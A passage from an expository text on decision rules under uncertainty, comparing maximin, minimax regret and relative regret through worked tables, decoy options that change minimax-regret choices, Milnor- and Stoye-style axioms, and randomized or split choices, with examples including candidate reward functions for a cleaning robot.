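When options are scored by value, the relative rule also maximizes the lowest ratio of an option's value to the optimum. EPFL's *Performance is Relative* (2023) explains that if the lowest ratio is 0.7, the option always earns at least 70 percent of what perfect foresight would have earned.

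### Three rules, three choices

The rules can all disagree with just three options and two objectives.

| Option | First objective | Second objective | Worst value | Max regret | Max relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Q | 70 | 8 | 8 | 30 | 30% |
| R | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50% |

Every option does worst under the second objective, so the absolute rule picks R, the best option there. The deviation rule picks P, which is never more than 6 below the optimum for an objective, while Q and R fall 30 and 50 short under the first. The relative rule picks Q, which never loses more than 30 percent of the optimum, whereas P loses 60 percent under the second objective, 6 out of a possible 10.

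If we divide each objective's values by its optimum, P, Q and R become (1, 0.4), (0.7, 0.8) and (0.5, 1). Both optima are now 1, so maximin and minimax regret agree and pick Q. Applying either rule to these rescaled values is equivalent to applying the relative rule to the original values.

The deviation and relative rules therefore tend to differ only when the optima are far apart. If the largest optimum is *k* times the smallest, the relative rule's choice has a max regret of at most *k* times the lowest achievable. In the example, *k* is 10, and Q's max regret is 5 times P's.

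### Units and zero points

Unlike ordinary regret, the relative rule is not sensitive to scale, because multiplying one objective's values by a positive number multiplies its regret and its optimum by the same factor. Adding a constant changes the optimum but not the regret, so the relative rule's choice depends on where each objective's zero is.

| Change | Absolute | Deviation | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
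| None | R | P | Q |
| Multiply the second objective by 10 | Q | Q | Q |
| Add 15 to the second objective | R | P | P |
| Add 200 to the first objective | R | P | R |

None of these changes affects which option is best under either objective, but a designer could make the relative rule pick any of the three by moving the zero points.

Shared costs have the same effect. Ordinary regret cancels them, which *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026) counts as an advantage, but the relative rule cancels them only in the numerator. Suppose two designs cost 10 and 15 in some scenario, so the second has a relative regret of 50 percent. Adding a shared cost of 90 to both lowers that to 5 percent. Under the relative rule, the cost of hydrogen infrastructure would therefore affect decisions about power stations, which Anderson and Zachary wanted to avoid.

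The relative rule's choice can even depend on whether we count successes or failures. Suppose that in a mild flood, one rescue plan saves 99 of 100 people and another saves 98, and that in a severe flood, the first saves 60 and the second 66. If we count people saved, the maximum relative regret is 9 percent for the first plan and 1 percent for the second. If we count deaths, it is 18 percent for the first plan and 100 percent for the second, because in the mild flood two people die under the second plan and only one under the first. The relative rule therefore picks the second plan when we count people saved and the first when we count deaths, while the absolute and deviation rules pick the second either way.

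### When the optimum is zero or negative

The ratio is undefined when the optimum is zero. In the original three-option table, the best option under r3 is standing by, which is worth 0, so the relative rule cannot score the two plans under that objective.

Minimizing relative regret favors worse options when the best achievable value is negative. If that value is −10 and an option is worth −20, the formula for values gives a relative regret of −100 percent, and an even worse option would score lower still. If every optimum is negative, the designer can treat the values as costs. But rewards often mix gains and penalties, so the optimum may be positive under one candidate objective and negative under another, and then neither the formula for values nor the one for costs works for every objective.

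An optimum slightly above zero causes a different problem. Suppose we add a third objective to the example, under which P, Q and R are worth 0.05, 0.01 and 0.03. The options differ by at most 0.04 under this objective, but Q now has a relative regret of 80 percent, so the relative rule switches from Q to R. The deviation rule still picks P. Like rescaling by the range, dividing by the optimum can give objectives with tiny stakes as much influence as the rest.

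Weber (2025), in *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, notes that a designer can always make the optima positive by adding constants to the objectives, and that this doesn't change which options are best under any objective. But the constants can change which option relative robustness picks, as the table of changes shows, so the designer needs a reason for them.

Like maximin, the relative rule also tends to recommend inaction. If inaction is worth 0, its relative regret is 100 percent under every objective with a positive optimum. Another option beats it only if it is worth more than 0 under all of those objectives, the same condition that maximin requires for acting. In the three-option table without r3, standing by has a max relative regret of 100 percent, compared with 117 percent for Plan A and 120 percent for Plan B. A designer who uses the relative rule and must choose one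 option outright would therefore stand by, whereas minimax regret picks Plan A.

### The competitive ratio

Computer scientists use the cost version of the relative rule to judge online algorithms, which must handle each request before receiving the next. Weber traces this use to work by Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan in 1985. An algorithm's competitive ratio is its cost divided by the lowest cost achievable with all requests known in advance, calculated for the sequence of requests that makes this ratio highest. It equals 1 plus the algorithm's maximum relative regret.

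In a standard example, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and doesn't know how many days the season will last.

| Plan | Highest cost | Max regret | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on the first day | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Rent for 4 days, then buy | 14 | 9 | 2.8 |
| Rent for 9 days, then buy | 19 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Rent for 10 days, then buy | 20 | 10 | 2 |

Each plan's worst case is a season that ends on the day the skier buys. Under the absolute rule the skier buys at once, because every other plan can cost more than 10. The first three plans tie under the deviation rule, because in each the skier pays 10 on the last day when another day's rental would have cost 1. The relative rule picks renting for nine days, because the extra 9 is a much smaller share of a ten-day season's cost than of a one-day season's.

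A ratio suits online algorithms because sequences can be any length. Extra cost usually grows with length, so a rule based on differences would often have no finite worst case, or would depend on the longest sequence the designer allowed. Costs also have a natural zero, which candidate reward functions often lack.

### The rules on the same problem

Weber computes all three rules for a choice with several criteria whose weights are unknown. An option's value is the weighted average of its scores, and any weighting is possible. For the relative rule, it is enough to compare an option's score on each criterion with the best score on that criterion. If an option earns at least 30 percent of the best score on every criterion, its weighted average is at least 30 percent of the weighted average of those best scores. No option can exceed that average, so the option has at least 30 percent of the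 best option's value under every weighting.

Weber's example has five options with invented scores.

| Option | Scores on three criteria | Worst score | Max regret | Lowest share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24, 20, 16 | 16 | 44 | 26.7% |
| 2 | 7, 6, 32 | 6 | 28 | 27.3% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 60 | 1 | 23 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 22, 22, 16 | 16 | 44 | 26.7% |
| 5 | 12, 6, 36 | 6 | 24 | 27.3% |

The absolute rule picks options 1 and 4, and the deviation rule picks option 3. Options 2 and 5 tie under the relative rule, and Weber selects option 5 because it scores at least as well as option 2 on every criterion. He then multiplies the three criteria by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With these weights, the absolute rule picks option 5, the deviation rule picks options 1 and 4, and the relative rule still picks option 5.

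This illustrates the relative rule's main advantage, but the test changes only the units. If we add one point to every option's third score, options 1 and 4 each achieve at least 27.9 percent of the optimum, and the relative rule picks them instead. The margins in the original table were also small. Option 5 led by less than one percentage point under the relative rule, and its maximum regret was only 1 point higher than option 3's.

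Aissi and colleagues give an investment example in which the optima are closer together. An investor has 12 units of capital to divide among six projects, whose profits depend on which of three scenarios occurs. The highest possible profits in the three scenarios are 17, 17 and 13.

| Projects | Profits | Worst profit | Max regret | Max relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 and 6 | 15, 12, 12 | 12 | 5 | 29% |
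| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | 16, 14, 12 | 12 | 3 | 18% |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 15, 15, 11 | 11 | 2 | 15% |

They list projects 2, 4 and 6 as the maximin choice and projects 2, 3 and 5 as the minimax-regret choice. Dividing their regrets by the optima gives the last column, where the relative rule picks the same projects as minimax regret. Their maximin choice is poor, however, because the projects in the second row use the same capital, guarantee the same 12 and earn more in the other two scenarios.

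Any worst-case rule can produce such ties, and a small weight on average performance breaks them. Weber adds a small multiple of the average share of the optimum. *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (2026), which plans energy investments by minimizing the largest relative regret, adds the mean regret over all scenarios with a weight of one thousandth. Without this term, nothing would keep costs down in the scenarios that don't determine the largest regret.

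A larger test, in *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (2026), compares only two of the rules. It solves 500 test cases in which a program must choose among 20 items whose worth it can only predict. With one method of constructing the set of possible values, switching from minimizing worst-case cost to minimax regret reduced mean regret from about 624 to 53. Mean cost fell by the same amount, about 571, because the average of the optimal costs is the same whatever one chooses. *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (2025) points out that average regret therefore ranks strategies exactly as average cost does, so using mean regret as the measure does not bias the comparison towards minimax regret.

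The option with the lowest average relative regret may not have the highest expected value. If the two objectives in the example with P, Q and R are equally likely, P has the highest expected value, 52, against 39 for Q and 30 for R. But P's average relative regret is 30 percent, while Q and R each have 25 percent. Minimizing average relative regret in effect divides each objective's probability by that objective's optimum.

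### Problems that suit each rule

Aissi and colleagues recommend the absolute rule for one-off decisions, such as where to build a highway, and for precautionary ones, such as how to protect against nuclear accidents. The rule also suits a decision maker who has to reach a fixed target whatever happens. It can compare candidate objectives only if they share a unit and a zero point.

The deviation rule suits people who will later be judged against what they could have achieved. Aissi and colleagues mention investors, who see the returns on shares they decided not to buy. The maximum regret is also an upper bound on how much a decision could improve if all the uncertainty were resolved, so it helps in deciding whether to seek more information. For candidate objectives, the rule requires a common unit but not a common zero point.

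Minimax regret is less suitable when the decision maker needs a guaranteed minimum result. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) calls regret formulations "inherently optimistic" and shows that the minimax-regret choice can protect less against the worst case than optimizing for the best guess. Weber makes a similar point about pricing. Suppose a seller knows only that a buyer will pay between 1 and 10. Minimax regret sets the price at 5, which limits the regret to 5 but earns nothing if the buyer would pay only 4. The relative rule and maximin both set it at 1, the only price that guarantees a sale, though EPFL criticizes maximin for setting prices to suit the lowest conceivable demand.

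The relative rule suits objectives that have a natural zero and a positive optimum but no common unit. One of Weber's applications is national energy policy, where governments weigh secure supply, affordability and environmental protection. Reward functions from different people also have no common unit, but they usually have no natural zero. A designer could set each person's zero at an agreed fallback, such as leaving the system switched off, provided that each person prefers some option to it. The rule would then compare how much of their own largest possible improvement each person gets, and it would rank the fallback above any option that left someone worse off.

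## Why can an option that is never chosen change a minimax-regret choice?

Suppose someone offers the designer in the three-option table a fourth option, Plan C, which is worth −20 under r1, 16 under r2 and −1 under r3. The designer turns it down under both rules. Adding Plan C still changes which of the original three options the designer chooses under minimax regret, though not under maximin.

| Option | Values under r1, r2, r3 | Max regret without Plan C | Max regret with Plan C |
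|---|---|---|---|
| Stand by | 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Plan A | 10, −1, −1 | 7 | 17 |
| Plan B | −2, 6, −1 | 12 | 12 |
| Plan C | −20, 16, −1 | – | 30 |

Minimax regret picks Plan A from the first three options and Plan B from all four. Adding Plan C raises the best value under r2 from 6 to 16, which adds 10 to every other option's regret under r2. Plan A's largest regret was already under r2, so its max regret rises from 7 to 17. Plan B's max regret stays the same because its largest regret is under r1, where Plan C doesn't change the best value. Maximin picks standing by in both cases, because an option's worst value does not depend on which other options are available.

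Minimax regret violates a condition that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under IIA, adding or removing an option that is not chosen should not change the choice among the rest. A stricter version requires any two options to rank the same way in every menu that contains both.

The effect persists when the designer can randomize. Without Plan C, the designer takes Plan A with probability 12/19 and Plan B otherwise. Adding Plan C lowers Plan A's probability to 2/19, even though Plan C itself is never chosen. Plan A also wins a pairwise choice against each of the other three plans, but minimax regret does not select it when all four are available.

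Halpern and Leung show the same reversal with a delivery robot that at first chooses to check its box of cupcakes. They then add a gamble with twice the gains and losses of continuing without checking. The robot doesn't take the gamble, but checking now has a maximum regret of 14,999, compared with 10,000 for continuing, so the robot continues.

In an MDP, the menu contains every policy that the available actions allow. Giving the cleaning robot a new tool adds many policies to the menu, and the robot's plan may change even if the new plan never uses the tool.

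### Steering the choice

Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is uniquely best under some objective, adding one suitable option makes the first option the minimax-regret choice. For example, standing by is uniquely best under r3, so adding a decoy can make it the minimax-regret choice.

1. Make the decoy better than the favored option by some amount *G* under the objective where the favored option is best. The favored option's regret there is now *G*, and every other existing option has a larger one.
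2. Choose *G* at least as large as the favored option's regret under each of the other objectives. Its max regret is then exactly *G*.
3. Make the decoy fall more than *G* short of the best existing value under every other objective. The decoy then has a larger max regret than the favored option and leaves the other benchmarks alone.

Standing by has regrets of 10 and 6 under r1 and r2, so a *G* of 10 is enough for minimax regret to choose it. Adding a Plan D worth −20, −20 and 10 under the three objectives provides that *G*. The max regrets are then 10 for standing by, 11 for Plan A, 12 for Plan B and 30 for Plan D. Whoever decides on the fourth option can therefore get Plan B chosen by adding Plan C, get standing by chosen by adding Plan D, or get Plan A chosen by adding nothing.

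Anderson and Zachary's formula for *G* can give too small a value. Suppose the favored option costs 5 in one scenario and 10 in the other, while its rival costs 6 and 0. The formula sets *G* at 5, but minimax regret still selects the rival, whose maximum regret is 6, compared with 10 for the favored option. A larger *G* fixes the proof, so the result still holds.

A decoy works only if the planner believes it is a real option and it does very well under one objective. These conditions limit manipulation but don't rule it out. Anderson and Zachary worry about planners who choose among projects from competing firms. Britain's National Grid, for instance, has used minimax regret in its yearly review of which network reinforcements to start. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects whose gains add up.

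| Project | Gain in scenario 1 | Gain in scenario 2 | Gain in scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | −3 | 2 |

If only X and Y are available, they tie under minimax regret, each with a maximum regret of 1. If Z is also available, the rule selects only Y, with a maximum regret of 2. The firm behind X then loses its contract because another firm proposed Z, even though Z is never built.

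One defense is to change the benchmark from the best option on the menu to the median one. Anderson and Zachary show that the steering result then fails, but still holds if the benchmark is the mean. The median does not restore IIA. In the three-option table, the median version selects standing by, and adding Plan C changes the choice to Plan B. But extravagant claims no longer help, because raising Plan C's value under r2 from 16 to 16,000 would not change the median.

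### What the axioms rule out

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that minimax regret can pick one option from a menu and a different one after an unchosen option becomes unavailable. Giving up IIA does buy something in return, and the mathematician John Milnor worked out what. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules for decisions without probabilities by the conditions, or axioms, that they satisfy. Puppe and Schlag restate the axioms from the version he published in 1954. Besides requiring a complete and consistent ranking within each menu, they include these:

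- **Symmetry.** Relabeling the objectives or the options changes nothing.
- **Domination.** An option that is worth more under every objective ranks higher.
- **Column duplication.** Listing an objective twice changes nothing.
- **Column linearity.** A constant added under one objective changes nothing, which is bonus invariance under another name.
- **Row adjunction.** Adding an option does not change how the existing ones rank. This is the strict version of IIA.

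Maximin satisfies all of these except column linearity, and minimax regret satisfies all except row adjunction. No rule can satisfy all of them.

An option worth 1 and 0 under two objectives ranks equally with one worth 0 and 1, by symmetry, because swapping the objectives' labels turns each option into the other. Subtracting 1 from both values under the first objective gives (0, 0) and (−1, 1), which still rank equally by column linearity. Listing the second objective twice then gives (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 1), which also rank equally. So a loss of 1 under one objective exactly cancels a gain of 1 under each of two others, whichever objective has the loss and whatever the starting values. Each row below differs from the row above it by one such exchange.

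| Option | First objective | Second objective | Third objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each option ties with the next when only those two are available. By row adjunction, these ties remain when all four are available, so option 4 ties with option 1. But option 4 is worth more under every objective, so the tie contradicts domination.

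A designer therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions. The choice can depend on an irrelevant bonus under maximin and on an irrelevant option under minimax regret. Maximizing expected value can avoid both problems, but it requires either treating some objectives as likelier than others or, with equal probabilities, letting duplicate objectives on the list affect the choice.

Puppe and Schlag think that column linearity has little intuitive appeal. They replace it with an independence axiom from Chernoff, who thus supplied both an objection to minimax regret and part of the case for it. The axiom concerns risks that the decision maker can't influence. Suppose the designer chooses between standing by and Plan A, and a fair coin toss decides whether the choice takes effect. If it doesn't, the outcome is worth −20 under r1 and 0 under r2 and r3, whatever the designer chose. Before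 the toss, standing by has expected values of −10, 0 and 0, and Plan A has expected values of −5, −0.5 and −0.5. Maximin now prefers Plan A, although it prefers standing by when there is no coin toss. Minimax regret prefers Plan A in both cases, because the toss halves every regret.

Their theorem covers rules that satisfy the first three axioms on the list and two technical ones, if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap. Among these, maximin is the only rule that satisfies both IIA and a limited version of independence, in which the unavoidable event has the same value in every state. Minimax regret is the only one that satisfies both full independence and a weaker version of IIA. Since the two rules differ, no rule in this class can satisfy both IIA and full independence.

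Anderson and Zachary reach a related conclusion without assuming symmetry. They consider rules that minimize a continuous function of an option's regrets, where the function never falls as a regret rises. If there are at least three options and such a rule satisfies IIA, it must be equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. This is because improving an option that sets the benchmark under one objective adds the same amount to the other options' regrets under that objective. IIA requires that this not change how any two of those other options rank, so adding the same amount to both options' regrets must leave their ranking unchanged. The only continuous functions that rank options this way are, in effect, weighted sums, with the weights acting as probabilities.

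So a designer who wants to judge options by regret and also satisfy IIA ends up with a prior, even if they didn't intend to.

### The independence that regret keeps

Minimax regret does satisfy the weaker condition that adding an option that is never strictly best does not change the ranking of the existing options. An option is never strictly best if, under each objective, some existing option is at least as good. Adding such an option does not raise any benchmark, so the regrets of the existing options stay the same. The condition does not cover Plan C, which is strictly best under r2.

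The condition allows the choice to switch to the new option, but not from one original option to another. Suppose we add a compromise to the original three options, worth 9 under r1, 5 under r2 and −1 under r3. It isn't the best option under any objective, but it is never more than 1 short of the best, so minimax regret picks it.

This condition is the main replacement for IIA in the modern axiomatizations. In 2008, the economist Takashi Hayashi axiomatized a version of the rule that evaluates each option by its largest expected regret over a set of probability distributions. Jörg Stoye axiomatized both that version and the one without probabilities in 2011. As Halpern and Leung summarize Stoye's result, minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies ten conditions. Maximin also satisfies most of them, including transitivity within a menu and a weak preference for hedging between equally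 good options. The conditions distinctive to minimax regret are full independence and the condition on options that are never strictly best. A further axiom requires the ranking of constant options, which are worth the same under every objective, to be independent of the menu.

A theorist can usually describe someone's preferences as one ranking of all options and then read off the choice from any menu. Galeazzi and Marti (2023), in *Choice Structures in Games*, explain why this fails for regret. In their example, a player has four actions and believes that her opponent will move right with a probability somewhere between 0.25 and 1. Three of her actions tie for the smallest maximum expected regret. If one of the three becomes unavailable, only one of the other two remains a best choice. A single ranking cannot make those two both equal and unequal, so the axioms have to start from a choice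 function, which lists the chosen options for every menu separately.

The weaker condition implies that only options that are strictly best under some objective can distort a minimax-regret choice. In an MDP, these are the policies that are optimal for at least one candidate objective. A designer who doubts a recommendation can remove these policies one at a time and check whether the choice changes, without testing the far larger number of policies that are optimal for none.

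### Measuring from the worst option

People's choices depend on the menu in a way that minimax regret does not reproduce. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, describe an experiment in which 106 people could keep $6 or trade it for a Cross pen, and 36 percent took the pen. Another 115 people were also offered an unattractive pen. Only 2 percent chose it, but the share choosing the Cross pen rose to 46 percent. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect. The unattractive pen is worse than the Cross pen in every respect, so it can't raise the best available value, which minimax regret uses as its benchmark, and adding it would not change the minimax-regret choice.

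Gulko and Leung propose a rule called maximin safety. It measures how far each option is above the worst one on the menu under each objective, and picks the option whose smallest margin is largest. In the general formula for benchmarks, *b(r)* is then the lowest achievable value under *r*. Hayashi had used the same rule in passing, under the name "maximin joy".

In one example, hunters run from a bear toward a bend in the road, where the ground may be wet or dry. Each hunter wants only to avoid being the slowest.

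| Option | Distance if wet | Distance if dry | Smallest margin over the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Hustle | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Jog | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Hustling is the safe choice when someone jogs, because on either surface someone will be slower than the hustler. If nobody jogs, sprinting and hustling tie, because each is the slowest on one surface.

Maximin safety makes sense for the hunters, whose survival depends on their rank, but it is harder to justify for candidate objectives. In the original three-option table, it recommends standing by. Adding a harmful Plan E, worth −2 under r1 and −11 under r2 and r3, makes it switch to Plan A. Plan A's values are unchanged, but its −1 under r2 and r3 is now 10 above the worst option. An MDP nearly always contains some terrible policy for each objective, so the choice would depend on how much damage the agent could have done.

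Gulko and Leung take Stoye's axioms for minimax regret, replace options that are never strictly best with options that are never strictly worst, and show that maximin safety is the only rule that satisfies the new axioms. They consider minimax regret and maximin safety about equally reasonable. That seems too generous to maximin safety outside competitions, because no designer wanted the worst policy, whereas a missed gain is something the designer could have had.

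### How serious is the objection?

Some choices ought to depend on which other options are available. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a polite guest who leaves the last apple in a basket but would take an apple if there were two, because taking one would then leave another for someone else. Adding Plan C has no such effect on Plans A and B, which achieve the same results as before under every objective. Plan C's presence matters only if falling short of what was possible matters in itself. Such a shortfall may well matter to an official whom others will judge with hindsight. For a designer who cares only about results, Plan B is 7 better than Plan A under r2 and 12 worse under r1, with or without Plan C.

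A menu might also be evidence about the objectives. If engineers spent a year developing Plan C, they may have had good reason to think r2 is the true objective. That would justify giving r2 more weight, but minimax regret depends on Plan C's value under r2, not on why anyone proposed it, so the same option found by accident would have the same effect.

A more practical reply is to fix the menu before anyone has an interest in changing it. This works best in an MDP, where the model of the world determines the menu and no bidder can add to it. The designer still has to decide which actions to model and which decisions to take together. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical projects and two scenarios. Carrying out a project adds 3 to costs in one scenario, and not carrying it out adds 4 in the other. A planner who minimizes maximum regret for each project separately carries out both,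 since 3 is less than 4. If the planner considers the projects together, only one goes ahead, because the maximum regret is 4 for one project, 6 for both and 8 for neither. Switching to maximin would not help here, because minimizing the highest cost gives the same answers.

The designer can instead fix the benchmarks and let the menu change. If the benchmarks stay at 10, 6 and 0, the best values in the original table, adding Plan C doesn't change any existing option's score, and Plan A is still chosen. IIA holds because each score depends only on the option itself and the fixed benchmarks. For the same reason, it holds for maximin and for the apprenticeship game, whose benchmarks don't depend on the menu. However, the score no longer limits how far an option can fall short of the best one available. Plan A still scores 7, but with Plan C available it can fall 17 short. Someone also has to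 justify the choice of menu used to set the benchmarks.

Critics also argue that preferences that reverse when the menu changes are irrational because others can exploit them. Anderson and Zachary give a case in which minimax regret, applied to two options at a time, ranks the second of three options above the first, the third above the second, and the first above the third. The same kind of cycle occurs in a simple table.

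| Option | First objective | Second objective | Third objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| L | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| M | 2 | 3 | 0 |

In a choice between K and L, K's maximum regret is 3 and L's is 2, so the minimax-regret rule picks L. For the same reason, it picks M over L and K over M. Someone who follows the rule and holds K might pay a little to swap it for L, pay again to get M, and pay a third time to get K back. But they would have to treat each pair as the whole menu and not anticipate the next offer. When all three options are on the menu, their maximum regrets are equal, so there is no reason to start swapping. Ranking options by maximum regret within a single menu never produces a cycle.

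A menu that changes on its own is a more realistic problem than a swindler who exploits the rule. Suppose the designer picks Plan B while Plan C is available, but Plan C is withdrawn the next day and minimax regret then favors Plan A. The designer must either switch and waste the work on Plan B or continue with a plan that the rule no longer supports.

The objection is therefore strongest when interested parties or chance determine which options are available, as in procurement, and weakest when a model fixes the set of policies. Even then, a designer should be able to say which unchosen policy sets the benchmark that determines the choice, and why that policy belongs in the comparison.

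### Keeping to a plan after the evidence arrives

New information can undermine a minimax-regret plan even if the menu stays the same. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, ask whether someone who chooses a rule for responding to data before seeing the data would still want to follow the rule afterwards.

Their main example is a choice between two treatments after a trial that assigned them by coin toss. One minimax-regret rule compares how far each treatment's number of successes is above half the number of people who received it. Suppose 550 of 1,000 people succeed with the old treatment and 99 of 100 with the new one. The old treatment is 50 above half and the new one is 49 above, so the rule keeps the old treatment, even though its success rate is 55 percent and the new one's is 99 percent. Coin tosses would almost never divide 1,100 people so unevenly,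 so this bad choice adds very little to the rule's expected regret as calculated before the trial. That low expected regret does not make the choice any better for someone who actually has these data.

Milder cases occur in Lim and Park's reanalysis of a Saudi experiment that told some men how many other men support women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who were told signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of the 16 who were not. The minimax-regret rule still recommends withholding the information from that subgroup. In 18 subgroups, some of them overlapping, it recommends withholding the information although a conventional test at the 10 percent level would favor providing it.

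Lim and Park propose a criterion that avoids this.

> min over rules of [ average over possible data of ( largest expected regret over the beliefs allowed after those data ) ]

The allowed beliefs might be all those that fit a confidence region. Regret is measured against the best action still available after the decision maker sees the data. The decision maker needs probabilities for the data but not for the underlying states. With candidate objectives, the data could be a person's answers to questions. The designer would need to say how likely each set of answers is, but not how likely each objective is.

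The axioms for this criterion start from Stoye's and add two. Under the first, the choice between two actions after certain data must not depend on what the plan prescribes for other data. The second imposes IIA, but only on options whose payoffs depend on the data alone. This restricted IIA and some of Stoye's axioms together imply the probabilities for the data, much as IIA forces probabilities on a regret-based rule in Anderson and Zachary's result. For options whose payoffs depend on the unknown state, the new criterion is still as sensitive to the menu as ordinary minimax regret.

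## Why do these rules recommend randomizing or splitting?

If a designer must pick one option from the original three-option table, minimax regret selects Plan A, which has a maximum regret of 7. Choosing randomly between Plan A and Plan B can lower the maximum expected regret. If the designer takes Plan A with probability *p* and Plan B otherwise, the expected regret is 12(1 − *p*) under r1, where Plan B is the mistake, and 7*p* under r2, where Plan A is the mistake. Raising *p* lowers the first amount and raises the second, so the maximum is lowest when they are equal, at *p* = 12/19.

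| Choice | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 | Regret under r3 | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Plan B | 12 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Plan A with probability 12/19, otherwise Plan B | 84/19 | 84/19 | 1 | 84/19, about 4.42 |

Adding a chance of standing by increases the maximum regret. With weights of 7/19 on r1 and 12/19 on r2, each plan has an average regret of 84/19, while standing by averages about 7.5. Any mixture that includes standing by therefore averages more than 84/19, so its regret must exceed 84/19 under at least one of the two objectives.

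Mixing lowers the max regret because the two plans do badly under different objectives. Their max regrets of 7 and 12 average about 8.8 with these probabilities, but the mixture's max regret is only half that. If both plans had their largest regret under the same objective, the mixture's max regret would equal the average, and the designer would do better to pick the plan with the smaller max regret.

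### What share to treat

The same calculation applies to a planner who can give a treatment to some people and not others. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, calls this diversification and compares it to spreading investments.

Suppose that treating everyone would change average welfare by between −*L* and *U*, and that the planner treats a randomly chosen share *s* of the population.

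- If the treatment helps, the planner should have treated everyone. The untreated share misses the benefit, so the regret is at most (1 − *s*)*U*.
- If the treatment harms, the planner should have treated nobody. The treated share suffers the harm, so the regret is at most *sL*.

The first limit falls as *s* rises and the second grows. They are equal at

> *s* = *U* / (*U* + *L*), where the max regret is *UL* / (*U* + *L*)

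If the treatment could gain 10 or lose 6, a planner who minimizes maximum regret treats 10/16 of the population, or 62.5 percent, and the maximum regret is 3.75. Treating everyone has a maximum regret of 6, and treating nobody has a maximum regret of 10. A planner restricted to these two choices treats everyone, because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss.

The restriction makes the choice sensitive to small changes. If *U* is 10 and *L* rises from 9.9 to 10.1, the restricted planner switches from treating everyone to treating nobody, while a planner who can split lowers the share treated by half a percentage point.

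*Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (Zhang, Luo and He, 2026) uses the restricted version for treatments whose results fall into ordered categories, such as poor, fair and good. Data on treated and untreated people show how common each result is with and without treatment, but only bound the share of people who benefit from treatment. Suppose treating someone who benefits gains 1 and treating anyone else loses 1. The minimax-regret policy then treats a group if the midpoint of its bounds is above one half. With bounds of 30 and 80 percent, it treats the whole group. A planner who could split the group would treat 60 percent, because the average effect lies between −0.4 and 0.6.

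Under Manski's formula for any two options, each option's share is proportional to the most by which it could beat the other. Plan A can beat Plan B by 12, and Plan B can beat Plan A by 7, so Plan A's share is 12/19, as found above. Minimax regret always splits between two options if either could be better, but with more options it may choose just one. In the earlier example, no mixture improves on the compromise that is never more than 1 short of the best option.

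The formula also assumes that welfare is the plain average. Suppose the status quo is worth 10 to each person and the treatment between 4 and 20, so *U* and *L* are still 10 and 6. If the planner instead values the logarithm of average welfare, so that each further gain counts for less, Manski's formula lowers the share given the treatment from 62.5 to about 45 percent. A difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so this planner is in effect minimizing relative regret. At 45 percent, the population gets at least about 73 percent of the best achievable average, whichever option is better.

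### A coin toss, a randomizing policy and a real division

A designer can spread a choice over several options by tossing a coin at the start, randomizing in each state, or dividing the resources. The cleaning robot can do all three. As before, it starts in the hall and can clean there or move to the kitchen. The table shows the robot's visitation frequencies and expected values under the two objectives from the first section.

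| Method | Cleaning the hall | Moving | Cleaning the kitchen | Value under first objective | Value under second objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin at the start between staying in the hall and going to the kitchen | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
| At each step in the hall, move with probability 1/11 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Clean the hall seven times, then move | 5.22 | 0.48 | 4.30 | 13.35 | 0.43 |

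The first two methods have identical frequencies, so they have the same expected value and expected regret under every reward function. We convert an initial coin toss into a policy that randomizes in each state by dividing each action's frequency by the total for its state. In the hall, moving has a frequency of 0.5 out of 5.5, so the robot moves with probability 1/11 at each step, whereas a fair coin at every step would send it to the kitchen much too soon.

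Individual runs still differ. Under the second objective, where cleaning the kitchen disturbs a sleeping child, the initial toss earns either 10 or −10. Randomizing at each step can earn −10, almost 10 or many values in between. The fixed schedule divides the robot's time without randomness and earns 0.43 in every run, though the robot has to count its steps.

Splitting a budget between plans, instead of choosing one at random, turns the expected regret into the actual regret. A designer who put 12/19 of the budget into Plan A and the rest into Plan B would never fall more than 4.42 short, provided that each plan's results are proportional to its funding. Many projects don't work this way; half a bridge, for example, is useless. Manski's planner avoids the problem by assuming that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else and that the population is very large.

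### Why the order of moves matters

Randomizing lowers maximum regret only if the adversary has to pick the objective before the coin lands. The adversary may know the probabilities but not the result. For Plans A and B, the formula for maximum regret depends on whether the adversary picks before or after the coin lands.

> Objective picked before the toss: max over *r* of [ *p* × regret of A under *r* + (1 − *p*) × regret of B under *r* ]
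>
> Objective picked after the toss: *p* × max regret of A + (1 − *p*) × max regret of B

The second formula gives 7*p* + 12(1 − *p*), which is lowest when the designer chooses Plan A with certainty. Randomizing doesn't help here, because an adversary who sees which plan was drawn can pick the worst objective for that plan.

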